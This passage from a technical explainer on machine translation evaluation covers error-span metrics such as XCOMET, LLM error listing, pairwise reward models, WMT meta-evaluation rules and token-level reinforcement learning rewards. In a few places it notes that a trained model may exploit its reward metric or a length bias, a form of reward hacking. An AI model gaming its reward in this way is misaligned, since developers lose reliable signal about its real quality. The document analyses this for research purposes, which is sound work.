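| at | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Major |
| least | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Critical |
| two | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | OK |

The neighbouring tokens "at" and "least" form one critical span. If the model also labels "they" and "slow" as minor errors and misses the stray space, the penalty is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, and s is (25 − 12)/25 = 0.52. If the directly predicted scores are 0.70 from the source, 0.55 from the reference and 0.58 from both, the final score is 0.078 + 0.183 + 0.193 + 0.116 = 0.57.

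If the model had labelled "least" as major too, s would rise to 0.72 but the final score would rise only to 0.61. The spans contribute just two ninths of the final score, so a severity label has a limited effect on it, whether the label is right or wrong.

Like the MQM score, the penalty ignores the length of a span. In one of the paper's examples, a German sentence about plasterwork that could not be restored was translated as "The room was very small and the bathroom was very small." XCOMET marked the entire translation as one critical error. The formula gives this an s of 0.6, which is better than the 0.52 for the lozenge sentence, even though the translation keeps none of the original meaning. Human MQM annotators have the "non-translation" category for such cases, but XCOMET's formula has no equivalent, so the directly predicted scores have to compensate.

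The score computed from XCOMET's error spans alone still correlates fairly well with human MQM scores. On WMT 2022 news translations, the XXL version's segment-level correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.395, compared with 0.361 for COMET-22, a much smaller model that doesn't mark errors in its output. A fairer comparison is with a 13-billion-parameter MetricX from 2022, which reached 0.421 by regression alone. XCOMET's final score reached 0.432 with the XXL version and 0.420 with the XL version.

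XCOMET marks errors without making its scores less accurate, but the marks don't appear to improve the scores much. Guerreiro and colleagues did not report results for a version trained on the same data without the error labels, which would have shown whether the labels improve the scores.

### Writing out the errors

A language model can also generate a list of errors as text. Fernandes and colleagues proposed AutoMQM, a prompt that instructs a model to list the major and minor errors in a translation and includes a few translations with human MQM annotations as examples. For the lozenge sentence, a good response might list "at least" as a major accuracy error and "they" as a minor fluency error. A program then adds up the penalties for these errors, so the language model doesn't have to produce a score.

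Models of that period were bad at choosing scores. Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 nearly always gave one of a few numbers, such as 50, 90 or 95, when asked for a score from 0 to 100. When the prompt contained one example with a score of 79, a PaLM-2 model gave 79 to many other translations. AutoMQM's scores were distributed much more like those of human annotators.

When the larger PaLM-2 model listed errors first, its segment-level correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.43 for English to German and from 0.35 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. The smaller model improved for Chinese but got worse for German. These figures slightly overstate AutoMQM's performance, because Fernandes and colleagues tried many sets of examples and reported results for the best ones.

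*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) provides broader evidence, comparing three language models' scores when they rated translations directly and when they listed the errors first. When the models had a reference translation, listing errors raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 74% to 85% for Llama 2, from 70% to 84% for Mixtral and from 87% to 91% for GPT-3.5. It also improved segment-level accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and language pair, though the best regression metric remained ahead.

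The improvement depended on separating the task of listing errors from the task of counting them. Mixtral ordered 60% of system pairs correctly when it did both in a single response, and 84% when it counted the errors in a second step. A simple text-matching program did the counting about as well, which is a good reason to have a language model find the errors and a program count them.

*GEMBA-MQM* (2023) describes a similar method, which prompts GPT-4 with the same three annotated examples for every translation and has it mark errors without a reference translation. InstructScore, from the same year, is a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4's output to mark errors and explain them.

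A generated list of errors can also include omissions, whereas XCOMET can only label words that appear in the translation. In a version of the GEMBA-MQM prompt from *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), one example records an omission as an empty span, with an explanation that the phrase "the account holder" is missing from the German.

The language models behind these results are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method with newer ones. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the GEMBA-MQM procedure to models that reason before answering, including DeepSeek-R1. These models reported errors in translations that human annotators considered error-free. Training them on artificial examples of reasoning that followed the MQM steps shortened their reasoning by a factor of about 35 and raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter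 model by 8.7 points.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-as-Experts*, found that listing more MQM error types in the prompt led models to find more of the real errors but also to report more false ones. They trained a small classifier to choose which types to include for each translation, and this worked better than giving every translation the same list.

### Finding the marked words again

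A program that uses a generated list of errors needs the position of each one. XCOMET labels individual tokens, so the positions of the errors it marks are known. A language model might instead write that an error runs from character 5 to character 13.

Language models often get character positions wrong. They process text as tokens of varying length, and the input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or before it. To give the position of a word near the end of a paragraph, the model has to work out the length of every earlier token and add them up. Any small mistake shifts the span onto the wrong letters. A model that can run code can avoid this, but it is easier to have the model copy the erroneous words and let a program find them in the text.

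Searching for a span's text fails when the same words occur more than once. In the English-to-German MQM data from WMT 2024, Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of the marked spans were not unique, mostly because they were punctuation marks or short, common words. To handle such repeats, they designed GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 trained on MQM annotations. For each error, it writes the span, severity and category in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. If the span isn't unique, it also copies some of the surrounding text.

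One example is a German translation about a lamp timer, which ends with the words "im Büro mit Zimmerpflanzen oder im Urlaub" (in the office with houseplants or on holiday).

Suppose the error is the last "im". Those two letters appear three times in this phrase alone, including once inside "Zimmerpflanzen". The training data therefore include the word on each side, giving "oder im Urlaub", which occurs only once. If that were still ambiguous, the data would include as many more words as needed to make it unique. For Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, the context is extended one character at a time.

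The context improved GemSpanEval's result on the official test by only 0.08 points. That test counts characters, and the ambiguous spans contain only about 5% of all marked characters. Context would matter more to a developer who wanted to correct or penalise each error separately, since without it a fifth of the corrections could end up in the wrong place.

Training on marked errors did not always help models find errors. GemSpanEval found errors about as well as XCOMET overall, but for Japanese to Chinese, the original Gemma 3, which had no such training, did better than both. Juraska and colleagues think this is because annotators' habits vary so much between years and languages. A model that has learned one group's habits may do worse when tested on another group's marks.

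### Training on pairs instead

Disagreement between annotators is a problem for regression too. If one annotator gives a translation a penalty of 1 and a stricter annotator gives it 4, the model gets two incompatible targets. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) therefore trains a metric to predict which of two translations is better, using the usual method for reward models.

Suppose a lenient annotator gives translations A and B penalties of 1 and 3, and a strict one gives them 4 and 6. Their penalties differ, but both prefer A by 2 points. Comparing the translations removes the difference in strictness, but only if the same person scored both, as with system rankings.

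ReMedy takes two translations of the same source and keeps the pair only if their human scores differ by enough. The threshold is 25 points out of 100 for DA and 0.1 for MQM. A language model with a small scoring layer gives each translation a reward r, and training reduces

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

where r⁺ is the reward of the better translation, r⁻ that of the worse one, and m the difference between their human scores. Without m, a reward difference of 2 gives a loss of 0.13. If m is 2, the loss is 0.69, the same as for equal rewards without m, so the model has to separate the two translations further.

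Tan and Monz found that this loss alone made the rewards grow without limit, reaching an average of 17 in one experiment. They added a penalty for rewards above 3 or below −3, which raised the average accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter version from 65.9% to 72.9%. Adding the margin m had a much smaller effect, improving segment-level accuracy by 0.3 points but reducing system-level accuracy by 1.1.

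The best evidence for training on pairs comes from comparing two metrics built on the same 0.5-billion-parameter XLM-R model. On WMT 2022, ReMedy put 85.8% of system pairs in the right order, compared with 82.8% for a COMET trained by regression. The difference was smaller at segment level, 55.4% to 54.5%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on pairs, because ReMedy's data included pairs built from MQM scores while that version of COMET learned from DA. Tan and Monz also dropped DA pairs with similar scores, which removed some of the noisiest comparisons.

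The larger ReMedy, with 9 billion parameters, did well against the leading metrics of 2024 on the MQM data but not on the ESA data:

| Metric, tested on WMT 2024 | Systems, MQM | Segments, MQM | Systems, ESA | Segments, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 85.6% | 58.5% | 86.4% | 56.5% |
| XCOMET | 86.6% | 57.6% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| ReMedy | 86.4% | 60.2% | 83.0% | 55.7% |

Tan and Monz trace the ESA result mainly to translation into Hindi and Icelandic, which the underlying language model may not know well.

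Regression has since caught up with ReMedy. The best version of MetricX-25 in the earlier table scored 61.1% for segments and 85.8% for systems on the same MQM data, slightly ahead of ReMedy on one measure and slightly behind on the other. However, it had a newer and larger base model and an extra year of training data, and its developers used these test sets to choose the final version. The results are close enough that the base model and the data probably matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

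In *Remedy-R*, a successor to ReMedy, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 60,000 pairs of translations to write an explanation of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness before scoring it. The model gets no reward if it puts the two translations in the wrong order. If the order is right, it gets more reward the closer its scores are to the human ones. The researchers argue that marking spans is a poor way to explain quality because it handles omissions and the coherence of a whole text badly.

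Remedy-R quotes phrases as errors even though it never trained on marked spans. Its reward doesn't depend on whether a human would mark the same phrases, so a model could learn to give accurate scores with unreliable explanations. Tan and colleagues had another language model rate how well the explanations fitted the texts. The largest version averaged about 80 out of 100, but this is weak evidence without human checks. Remedy-R's scores were less accurate than ReMedy's for individual segments on WMT 2022 (55.2% against 58.9%), though about equally accurate for systems.

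These results weaken the argument that a model trained on preference pairs will score outputs less accurately than one trained on detailed annotations. ReMedy is trained without error locations, yet it scores translations about as well as metrics trained with them. Even training on how much better one translation was, in addition to which was better, helped little.

However, Tan and Monz built ReMedy's training pairs from existing DA and MQM scores rather than by asking annotators to compare two translations. The pairs for Remedy-R came entirely from MQM, where a professional had searched each translation for errors before the pairs were ranked. ReMedy's results therefore support training on pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether annotators' quick preferences would be equally good data.

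A developer can collect error marks and preference pairs from the same annotation work. Annotators mark errors in several responses to the same request, and a program turns the marks into scores and the scores into pairs. The developer can then train an ordinary reward model on the pairs and use the marks to find out what the model gets wrong.

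## Testing whether a metric finds the right errors

Researchers test a metric by comparing its output with human judgements, a process called meta-evaluation. They can check whether the metric correctly ranks translation systems, whether it correctly ranks several translations of one segment, and whether it marks the same errors as people do. A metric that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

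### Measuring the rankings

WMT tests system rankings with soft pairwise accuracy. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human judges put in the same order. Like Kendall's tau, it treats a near tie the same as a clear win. The soft version also accounts for how certain each ordering is.

For each pair of systems, the organisers compute one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. Here a p-value near 0 means system A is clearly better, a value near 1 means system B is, and 0.5 means the scores favour neither. The metric's credit for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, and its final result is the average over all pairs.

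Suppose the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. The human and metric scores rank the two systems in opposite orders, so ordinary accuracy gives no credit. Soft accuracy gives 0.90, because both sets of scores show almost no difference between the systems. If the human p-value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.45, the rankings agree, but soft accuracy is only 0.56 because the human scores show a clear difference and the metric's scores show almost none.

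For single segments, WMT compares only translations of the same source text, because otherwise a metric could do well just by tracking which texts are hard to translate. Accuracy is the share of translation pairs that the metric ranks the same way as the human scores, including ties.

Many metrics produce scores with several decimal places and almost never give two translations the same score. The organisers therefore use tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as equal if they differ by less than some margin, and chooses the margin that gives the metric its highest accuracy. If people score three translations 90, 90 and 70, and a metric scores them 0.81, 0.80 and 0.60, the metric gets two of three pairs right without a margin and all three with a margin of 0.02. Calibration can't break ties, so an LLM judge that scores all three translations 90 gets only one pair right whatever the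 margin.

### The 2025 rankings

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics. The table shows average results for some of them on the 14 language pairs that had human references.

| Metric | Method | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
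| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Learned regression | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Learned regression | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, but simple reference-based baselines were best at ranking translations of a segment. This was a surprise because chrF, one of those baselines, dates from 2015 and has no training. Lavie and colleagues have no firm explanation, but the organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the segments were longer and fewer than before, and there were many new languages. Developers had also tuned some of the translation systems to score well on learned metrics. Replacing soft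 accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the system results, so the newer measure doesn't explain why the old baselines also did well at ranking systems.

Ties may partly explain the LLM judges' poor segment-level results, since older language models tended to repeat the same few scores. References also affect the results. For the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, TASER-Ref came first at segment level with 0.528. The system-level results of chrF and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 lower in pairs with weak references than in pairs with strong ones.

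The control in the last row is a reason to be careful with all the segment results. It has no access to the source, so it can't detect that "at least two lozenges" should be "at most", yet it did slightly better than GPT-4.1 and much better than Claude 4. A metric can evidently do fairly well on this test by judging how good a translation looks.

A high average can also hide serious failures. Some systems translated into Serbian in the Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric picked out translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best cut-off for each metric. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, Claude 4 reached 73% and chrF reached 17%.

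### When two spans match

Researchers testing whether a metric finds the right errors must decide when one of its marks matches a human mark. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) compared several rules for this and found that the choice of rule could move a metric from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

H is the set of spans that the metric marked, and G is the set that the annotator marked. The researchers pair spans from H with spans from G, using each span at most once, and choose the pairing that gives the highest F1. The matching rules differ in which pairs they allow and how much credit a pair earns.

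One of the paper's examples uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps". The annotator marked three errors, "The", "quick" and "fox". The metric marked two, "The quick" and "fox".

**Exact match** allows a pair only if both spans start and end at the same character. With |M| as the number of pairs,

precision = |M| / |H|, recall = |M| / |G|

Only "fox" matches. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40.

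**Partial overlap** uses the same formulas but lets two spans match if they share at least one character. "The quick" can now match "The" or "quick", but not both. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80.

**Partial overlap with partial credit** allows the same pairs but gives credit according to how much of each span the two have in common. For a metric span h and a human span g,

precision credit = |h ∩ g| / |h|, recall credit = |h ∩ g| / |g|

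where |h ∩ g| is the number of shared characters. Overall precision is the sum of the precision credits divided by |H|, and overall recall is the sum of the recall credits divided by |G|. "The quick" has nine characters, including the space, and shares five with "quick". This pair earns a precision credit of 5/9 and a recall credit of 1. The "fox" pair earns 1 for both. Precision is therefore (5/9 + 1)/2, or 0.78, recall is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.72.

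The WMT 2025 organisers counted characters instead of pairing spans, and gave half credit where the severity was wrong. The metric marked 12 characters, including all 11 that the annotator marked. Ignoring severity, its F1 is 0.96, even though it marked two errors and the annotator marked three.

The table compares this honest attempt with three sets of marks that exploit one rule or another.

| What the metric marks | Exact match | Partial overlap | Partial credit | Character count |
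|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The quick" and "fox" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| "The quick brown" and "fox jumps" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| "k brown f" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Each of the 11 wrong characters separately | 0 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the metric marks nearly the whole sentence and receives no penalty under partial overlap. In the third, it wrongly marks "brown". Marking only that word would score 0 under every rule, but the metric extends the mark by two characters on each side, so it overlaps two real errors and gets an F1 of 0.50. The last row is an example from Perrella and colleagues, in which a metric gets a perfect character score while reporting 11 errors instead of three.

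Another drawback of character counting is that long errors count for more than short ones, even though span length doesn't affect an MQM score.

Perrella and colleagues tested the rules on real data by taking error marks from four language models and lengthening them step by step. Scores under partial overlap rose as the marks became less precise. Scores under exact match dropped to almost zero after a small extension, which is too harsh because annotators often disagree about boundaries. Scores under partial credit fell gradually, and the researchers recommend this rule.

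Counting a partial overlap as a full match can distort results even if nobody is trying to cheat. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov and colleagues used this lenient rule to show that three merged language models matched professionals' marks better than another professional did. They also rescored some single models with partial credit. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored about the same under the lenient rule, but Claude's F1 fell from 47.3 to 36.8 and Gemini's from 47.9 to 39.6. Almost all of Claude's loss was in precision, so its marks were evidently longer than the professionals'. The merged models' lead over the professional is therefore less secure than it looks, because it was measured with the lenient rule.

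### How deleting findings can raise a score

Researchers also have to combine results from many translations, either by computing F1 for each segment and averaging the results (macro-averaging) or by pooling all the spans and computing F1 once (micro-averaging). This choice can reverse a ranking of metrics.

The problem arises on segments where the annotator marked no errors. The metric's F1 is 1 if it also marks nothing, but drops to 0 if it marks even one comma as an error. In the MQM data that Perrella and colleagues examined, between 19% and 77% of translations had no marked errors, depending on the year and language pair.

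Suppose a test has ten segments. Six have no errors and the other four have five errors each. One metric finds two errors in each of the four flawed segments, with exact boundaries, and wrongly marks one error in each of three error-free segments. A second metric marks nothing.

| | Average of segment F1 | F1 from pooled spans |
|---|---|---|
| Metric that finds 8 of the 20 errors | 0.53 | 0.52 |
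| Metric that finds nothing | 0.60 | 0 |

The useless metric ranks first if researchers average scores over segments. Perrella and colleagues saw the same effect when they randomly deleted error marks made by language models. As they deleted more, the segment average rose but pooled F1 fell. The segment average rose further when they deleted marks only in segments where a model had marked a single error.

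A metric's rank can depend heavily on whether results are averaged over segments or pooled. At WMT 2025, a metric from the translation software company Phrase found only about 6% of the human-marked errors in the MQM part of the test. Perrella and colleagues compared 13 metrics on that data, and Phrase's ranked first under every matching rule when they averaged over segments. When they pooled the spans, it ranked last under matching with partial credit.

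WMT26 adopted partial credit with pooled spans as its main measure for locating errors and added weights for severity. A minor error has a weight of 0.25 and a major one has a weight of 1, so missing one major error counts as much as missing four minor ones. A metric that finds an error but gets its severity wrong receives reduced credit.

### How close metrics come to people

In the WMT 2025 findings, Lavie and colleagues compare five metrics whose average character-level F1 ranged from about 9% to 13%. The best, GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5%, and XCOMET-XXL averaged 12.6%. They give the human average as 47%, but the 14 human figures they list average 40%. Later papers repeat the 47% and cite the 9% to 13% range as the scores of the best metrics, though it covers all five in the main comparison.

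The human figures also vary widely, from 12% for English-to-Japanese to 93% for English-to-Maasai. The highest are for Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where many translations were hallucinated or in the wrong language, dialect or script. Annotators often marked bad translations in Maasai and Arabic from beginning to end, and when two people both do this, they agree on every character. In the other ten language pairs, both averages are low, at 27% for humans and 11% for the best metric, though the gap is still large.

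Even the 27% may be too high. WMT collected two sets of annotations for these translations, but Perrella and colleagues warn that the same person may sometimes have produced both. They therefore used older MQM data in which three different people had annotated each translation. They treated one set of annotations as correct and compared the other two sets and the output of four language models with it. The table gives F1 with partial credit and pooled spans.

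| Data | Two human evaluators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 41.3 and 43.6 | 31.1 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 29.9 |
| English to German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 |

The human evaluators clearly outperformed the models for German. In the other two rows, the best model beat one human evaluator and came close to the other. The two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, had no special training for finding translation errors.

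These figures don't contradict the 2025 findings. The two papers use different language pairs, annotation protocols and matching rules, so their human scores aren't directly comparable. The useful comparison is between people and metrics within the same test.

The two papers conflict about AIP, a WMT 2025 entry based on OpenAI's reasoning models. Lavie and colleagues report that it marks too much, with 10% precision and 20% recall over all languages. Perrella and colleagues report that it marks too little, with 35% precision and 10% recall on the MQM part. Swapped precision and recall columns in one of the papers could explain this. F1 is the safer number to use because such a swap doesn't change it.

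Newer models have narrowed the gap on some of the 2025 data. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov and colleagues tested their merged evaluator on samples from three of the ESA language pairs, using the lenient overlap rule. It scored 30.4 for Czech to German, compared with 27.2 for a second human annotator. It scored lower than the annotator for English to Italian (18.2 against 22.6) and English to Chinese (16.1 against 16.7).

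### Right scores from wrong errors

Metrics look better when researchers compare only their scores. Proietti and colleagues did this and found that the best metrics matched or beat human annotators. Perrella and colleagues used much of the same human data but compared the locations of the errors, and the humans usually did better.

They suggest that mistakes can cancel out in a score. In the lozenge example, a metric that misses "at least" but wrongly marks "in the mouth" as a major error still gives system A the correct penalty of 7.1, so it gets a perfect result in a test that compares only scores.

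Annotators may also share habits about where to begin and end a mark, which would raise their scores on a test of error location without making them better at noticing errors.

Scoring translations and locating their errors seem to be partly separate abilities. On the English-to-Russian data in *Beyond Prompts*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro located errors about equally well, with F1 scores of 48.5 and 47.9. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks ranked two translations in the same order as the professionals' marks in 74.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% for GPT-4.1. When Gemini 3 Flash was given two translations together instead of one at a time, its accuracy in choosing the better one rose from 68.0% to 73.3%, while its F1 fell from 43.4 to about 40.5.

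System rankings are even less informative about individual errors. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 mini to check each translation three times: for accuracy, for fluency, and for names and terms that change within a document. They could not measure the metric's accuracy because the organisers had not yet released the human annotations. Removing the third check changed about 10% of the segment scores but left the overall system ranking the same. A test of system rankings would therefore have given the same result with or without the check for inconsistent names and terms.

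### Finding translations without errors

WMT (2026) added a task in which a metric only has to classify whether a translation is free of errors. A company could publish error-free translations without paying anyone to check them. A segment counts as error-free if the annotator scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. Metrics may not use a reference translation, since a company that already had a good human translation wouldn't need a machine translation.

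The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of error-free segments that the metric correctly accepts and TN the number of faulty ones it correctly rejects. FP is the number of faulty segments it accepts, and FN the number of error-free ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means every decision was right, and 0 means the decisions had no correlation with the correct ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 segments are error-free. A metric that accepts everything is right 60% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. A metric that accepts 400 of the error-free segments and 100 of the faulty ones is right 70% of the time and has an MCC of 0.41.

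For a company, the 100 faulty segments may matter much more than the 200 good ones that the metric rejected. MCC doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, so the organisers also plan to report precision and recall.

A translation counts as "error-free" when one annotator marked nothing in it, but WMT's annotators can miss most of the errors that professionals find. In their earlier study of English-to-Russian translation, Popov and colleagues found that XCOMET and GEMBA-MQM covered 81% to 85% of the errors WMT's annotators marked but only 33% to 44% of those professionals marked.

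Sparse human marks can also lower a good metric's measured precision, because the test counts a false alarm when the metric finds a real error that the annotator missed. The merged evaluator from *Beyond Prompts* had a precision of 45.8% against professionals' marks for Russian, but only 10.5% and 9.2% against WMT's ESA marks for Italian and Chinese. The languages differ too, so the annotators may not explain the whole drop. Still, tuning the evaluator to the ESA marks might well make it miss real errors.

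### Reward-model benchmarks

A typical benchmark for reward models pairs each request with two responses, one of which people have judged better. The reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better response higher. This is like WMT's segment test with two translations and no ties, and it has the same weakness of not checking why one response scored higher.

Suppose one answer about a historical treaty gives the wrong year, and another gives the right year and is also longer. A reward model that scores answers by length alone will rank this pair correctly. If a developer then uses it for training, the language model will learn to write longer answers, but the training won't specifically reward correct dates.

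Language model developers could easily borrow these controls from translation research. For example, they could train a reward model that is given responses without the requests, like the WMT control that is not given the source. If the model scores well on a benchmark, the benchmark contains clues that have little to do with answering the request.

Marked errors allow a more direct test. The developer can correct only the wrong year and check that the reward goes up, then reword a passage that nobody marked and check that the reward hardly changes. The test also works for a reward model that returns a single number, since the model doesn't have to mark the error itself. A few hundred carefully annotated responses might be enough to expose a strong preference for length or a confident tone. But the annotations need to be thorough, because an unmarked passage may contain an error that the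 annotator missed.

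## Using marked errors as a training reward for translation models

Metrics can also be used as reward models to train translation systems through reinforcement learning. Researchers have usually given each translation a single score, but some now give each word its own reward, based on the errors a metric has marked.

### One reward for the whole translation

If a system writes "at least two lozenges" where it should write "at most", a single low score for the sentence makes every word in it less likely, including the correct ones. The model can still learn which words were wrong, because "two lozenges" will also appear in good translations and "at least" mostly won't. But this takes many samples, and more words share the same score in a longer text.

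In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used XCOMET's error marks to give each token its own reward.

They adapted two training algorithms, REINFORCE and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Training tries to make these quantities as large as possible:

| | One reward per translation | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|
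| REINFORCE | E[R log p(ŷ)] | E[Σ rₜ log p(ŷₜ)] |
| PPO | E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)] | E[Σ min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)] |

- ŷ is a translation that the model produced, and ŷₜ is its token number t. Σ adds up the values for all its tokens.
- p(ŷ) is the probability that the model gives the translation, and p(ŷₜ) is the probability it gives token t after the source text and the tokens before it.
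- E is the average over translations sampled from the model.
- R is the reward for the whole translation, and rₜ is the reward for token t.
- ρ is the new probability divided by the probability before the current round of updates, for the whole translation or for token t.
- A is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected.
- clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number.

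Since log p(ŷ) is the sum of log p(ŷₜ) over all tokens, ordinary REINFORCE multiplies every token's term by the same R, the reward for the whole translation. The token-level version replaces R with rₜ, the reward for that token. Token-level PPO also uses rₜ but limits the size of each update. If the clipping limit ε is 0.2, making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not raise the objective any further in that round.

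### From severities to rewards

Ramos and colleagues use a severity map to give each token a reward of 8 if it is correct, 4 if it is in a minor error, 2 if it is in a major error and 1 if it is in a critical error. XCOMET and the translation model may split words differently, so all the pieces of a word get the same reward.

Suppose a model writes "Take at least two lozenge a day" and splits "lozenge" into two tokens, "loz" and "enge". XCOMET marks "at least" as a critical error and "lozenge" as a minor one. The table uses an assumed expected reward of 6 per token and leaves out the effect of later rewards. For comparison, the last column uses a single reward for the whole sentence, 5.25, which is the average of the eight token rewards.

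| Tokens | Reward for each | Advantage, token rewards | Advantage, one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take, two, a, day | 8 | +2 | −0.75 |
| at, least | 1 | −5 | −0.75 |
| loz, enge | 4 | −2 | −0.75 |

If all eight tokens share one reward, training makes each of them slightly less likely. Training with a separate reward for each token makes the four correct ones more likely and lowers the probability of "at least" the most.

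Longer error spans count for more in this reward, unlike in an MQM score. "At least" gets two low rewards because it has two tokens, and a misspelled word gets more of them if the model splits it into more tokens.

### Why the weights had to change

Ramos and colleagues also tried the standard MQM weights and three other maps when training an English-to-French translation model. Higher scores are better for both metrics in the table.

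| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 | 45.63 |
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 | 46.58 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 | 45.68 |
| Correct or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 | 45.44 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 | 45.89 |
| MQM, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 | 41.47 |

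With the standard weights, reinforcement learning was no better than the earlier fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues think that abrupt jumps between rewards make training unstable and that gradual steps work better. This can't be the whole explanation, because the map from −1 to −8, which also doubles at each step, barely helped.

Part of the problem may be that the maps reward things other than accuracy. Under the standard weights a correct word scores 0, so a translation that leaves out every difficult phrase can still get the best possible total, 0. The map from −1 to −8 penalises even correct words, which favours short translations. A reward of 8 per correct word discourages omissions, though it could also encourage padding. The "correct or wrong" map also rewards correct words, but it didn't help either. The maps differ in several ways, and a test on one language pair can't show which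 difference mattered.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors because it gave stable system rankings. There was no particular reason to expect it to work as a training signal, so anyone who reuses evaluation weights as rewards should test them first.

### Did the translations improve?

Ramos and colleagues trained the translation model NLLB (1.3 billion parameters) and two language models, Tower (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The datasets contained 242,000 English-French examples and 42.3 million English-German ones, although training stopped once the rewards levelled off. The team compared token rewards with ordinary fine-tuning, several kinds of sentence-level reward, and CPO, which trains directly on preference pairs.

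The fairest baseline for token rewards is a sentence-level reward averaged from the same XCOMET marks. The table shows how many points token rewards gained or lost relative to this baseline.

| Model and test | XCOMET | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English to German, 2018 | +0.68 | +1.17 | +0.88 | −0.40 | +0.18 |
| NLLB, German to English, 2018 | +0.85 | +0.70 | +0.90 | +0.16 | −0.20 |
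| NLLB, English to French, 2017 | +0.49 | +1.09 | +1.18 | +0.82 | −7.53 |
| NLLB, French to English, 2017 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.36 | +0.45 | −6.49 |
| NLLB, English to German, 2024 | +0.30 | +1.03 | +1.89 | +2.28 | +1.11 |
| Tower, English to German, 2024 | +1.70 | +2.25 | +1.25 | +1.34 | +1.87 |
| Gemma 2, English to German, 2024 | +1.00 | +0.73 | +0.80 | +0.92 | +0.25 |

The main weakness of these results is that XCOMET supplied the reward, so a higher XCOMET score may only mean that the model has learned to exploit the metric. COMET-22 is a weak check because it comes from the same family of metrics and was trained on similar data. BLEU is more independent, since it only counts word sequences shared with a reference, and it rose in six of the seven tests. The XCOMET gains were also no larger than the others, which is some evidence that the model was not only exploiting XCOMET.

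The large drops in chrF for French are strange, and seem more likely to come from a difference in how Ramos and colleagues calculated chrF for these runs than from a real decline. They suggest that token rewards may come at the expense of character-level accuracy, but chrF was also about 7 points lower with the standard MQM weights, even though BLEU and COMET-22 had hardly changed.

When Ramos and colleagues computed the token rewards from BLEU instead of XCOMET, the results were about the same as with one BLEU score per sentence. The improvement therefore seems to depend on XCOMET's marks being informative, not just on rewarding every token. But XCOMET took about 400 times as long as BLEU to process each token.

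Human judges were less impressed. Two professional translators used direct assessment to score 200 English-to-German segments from the 2018 test:

| Training | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
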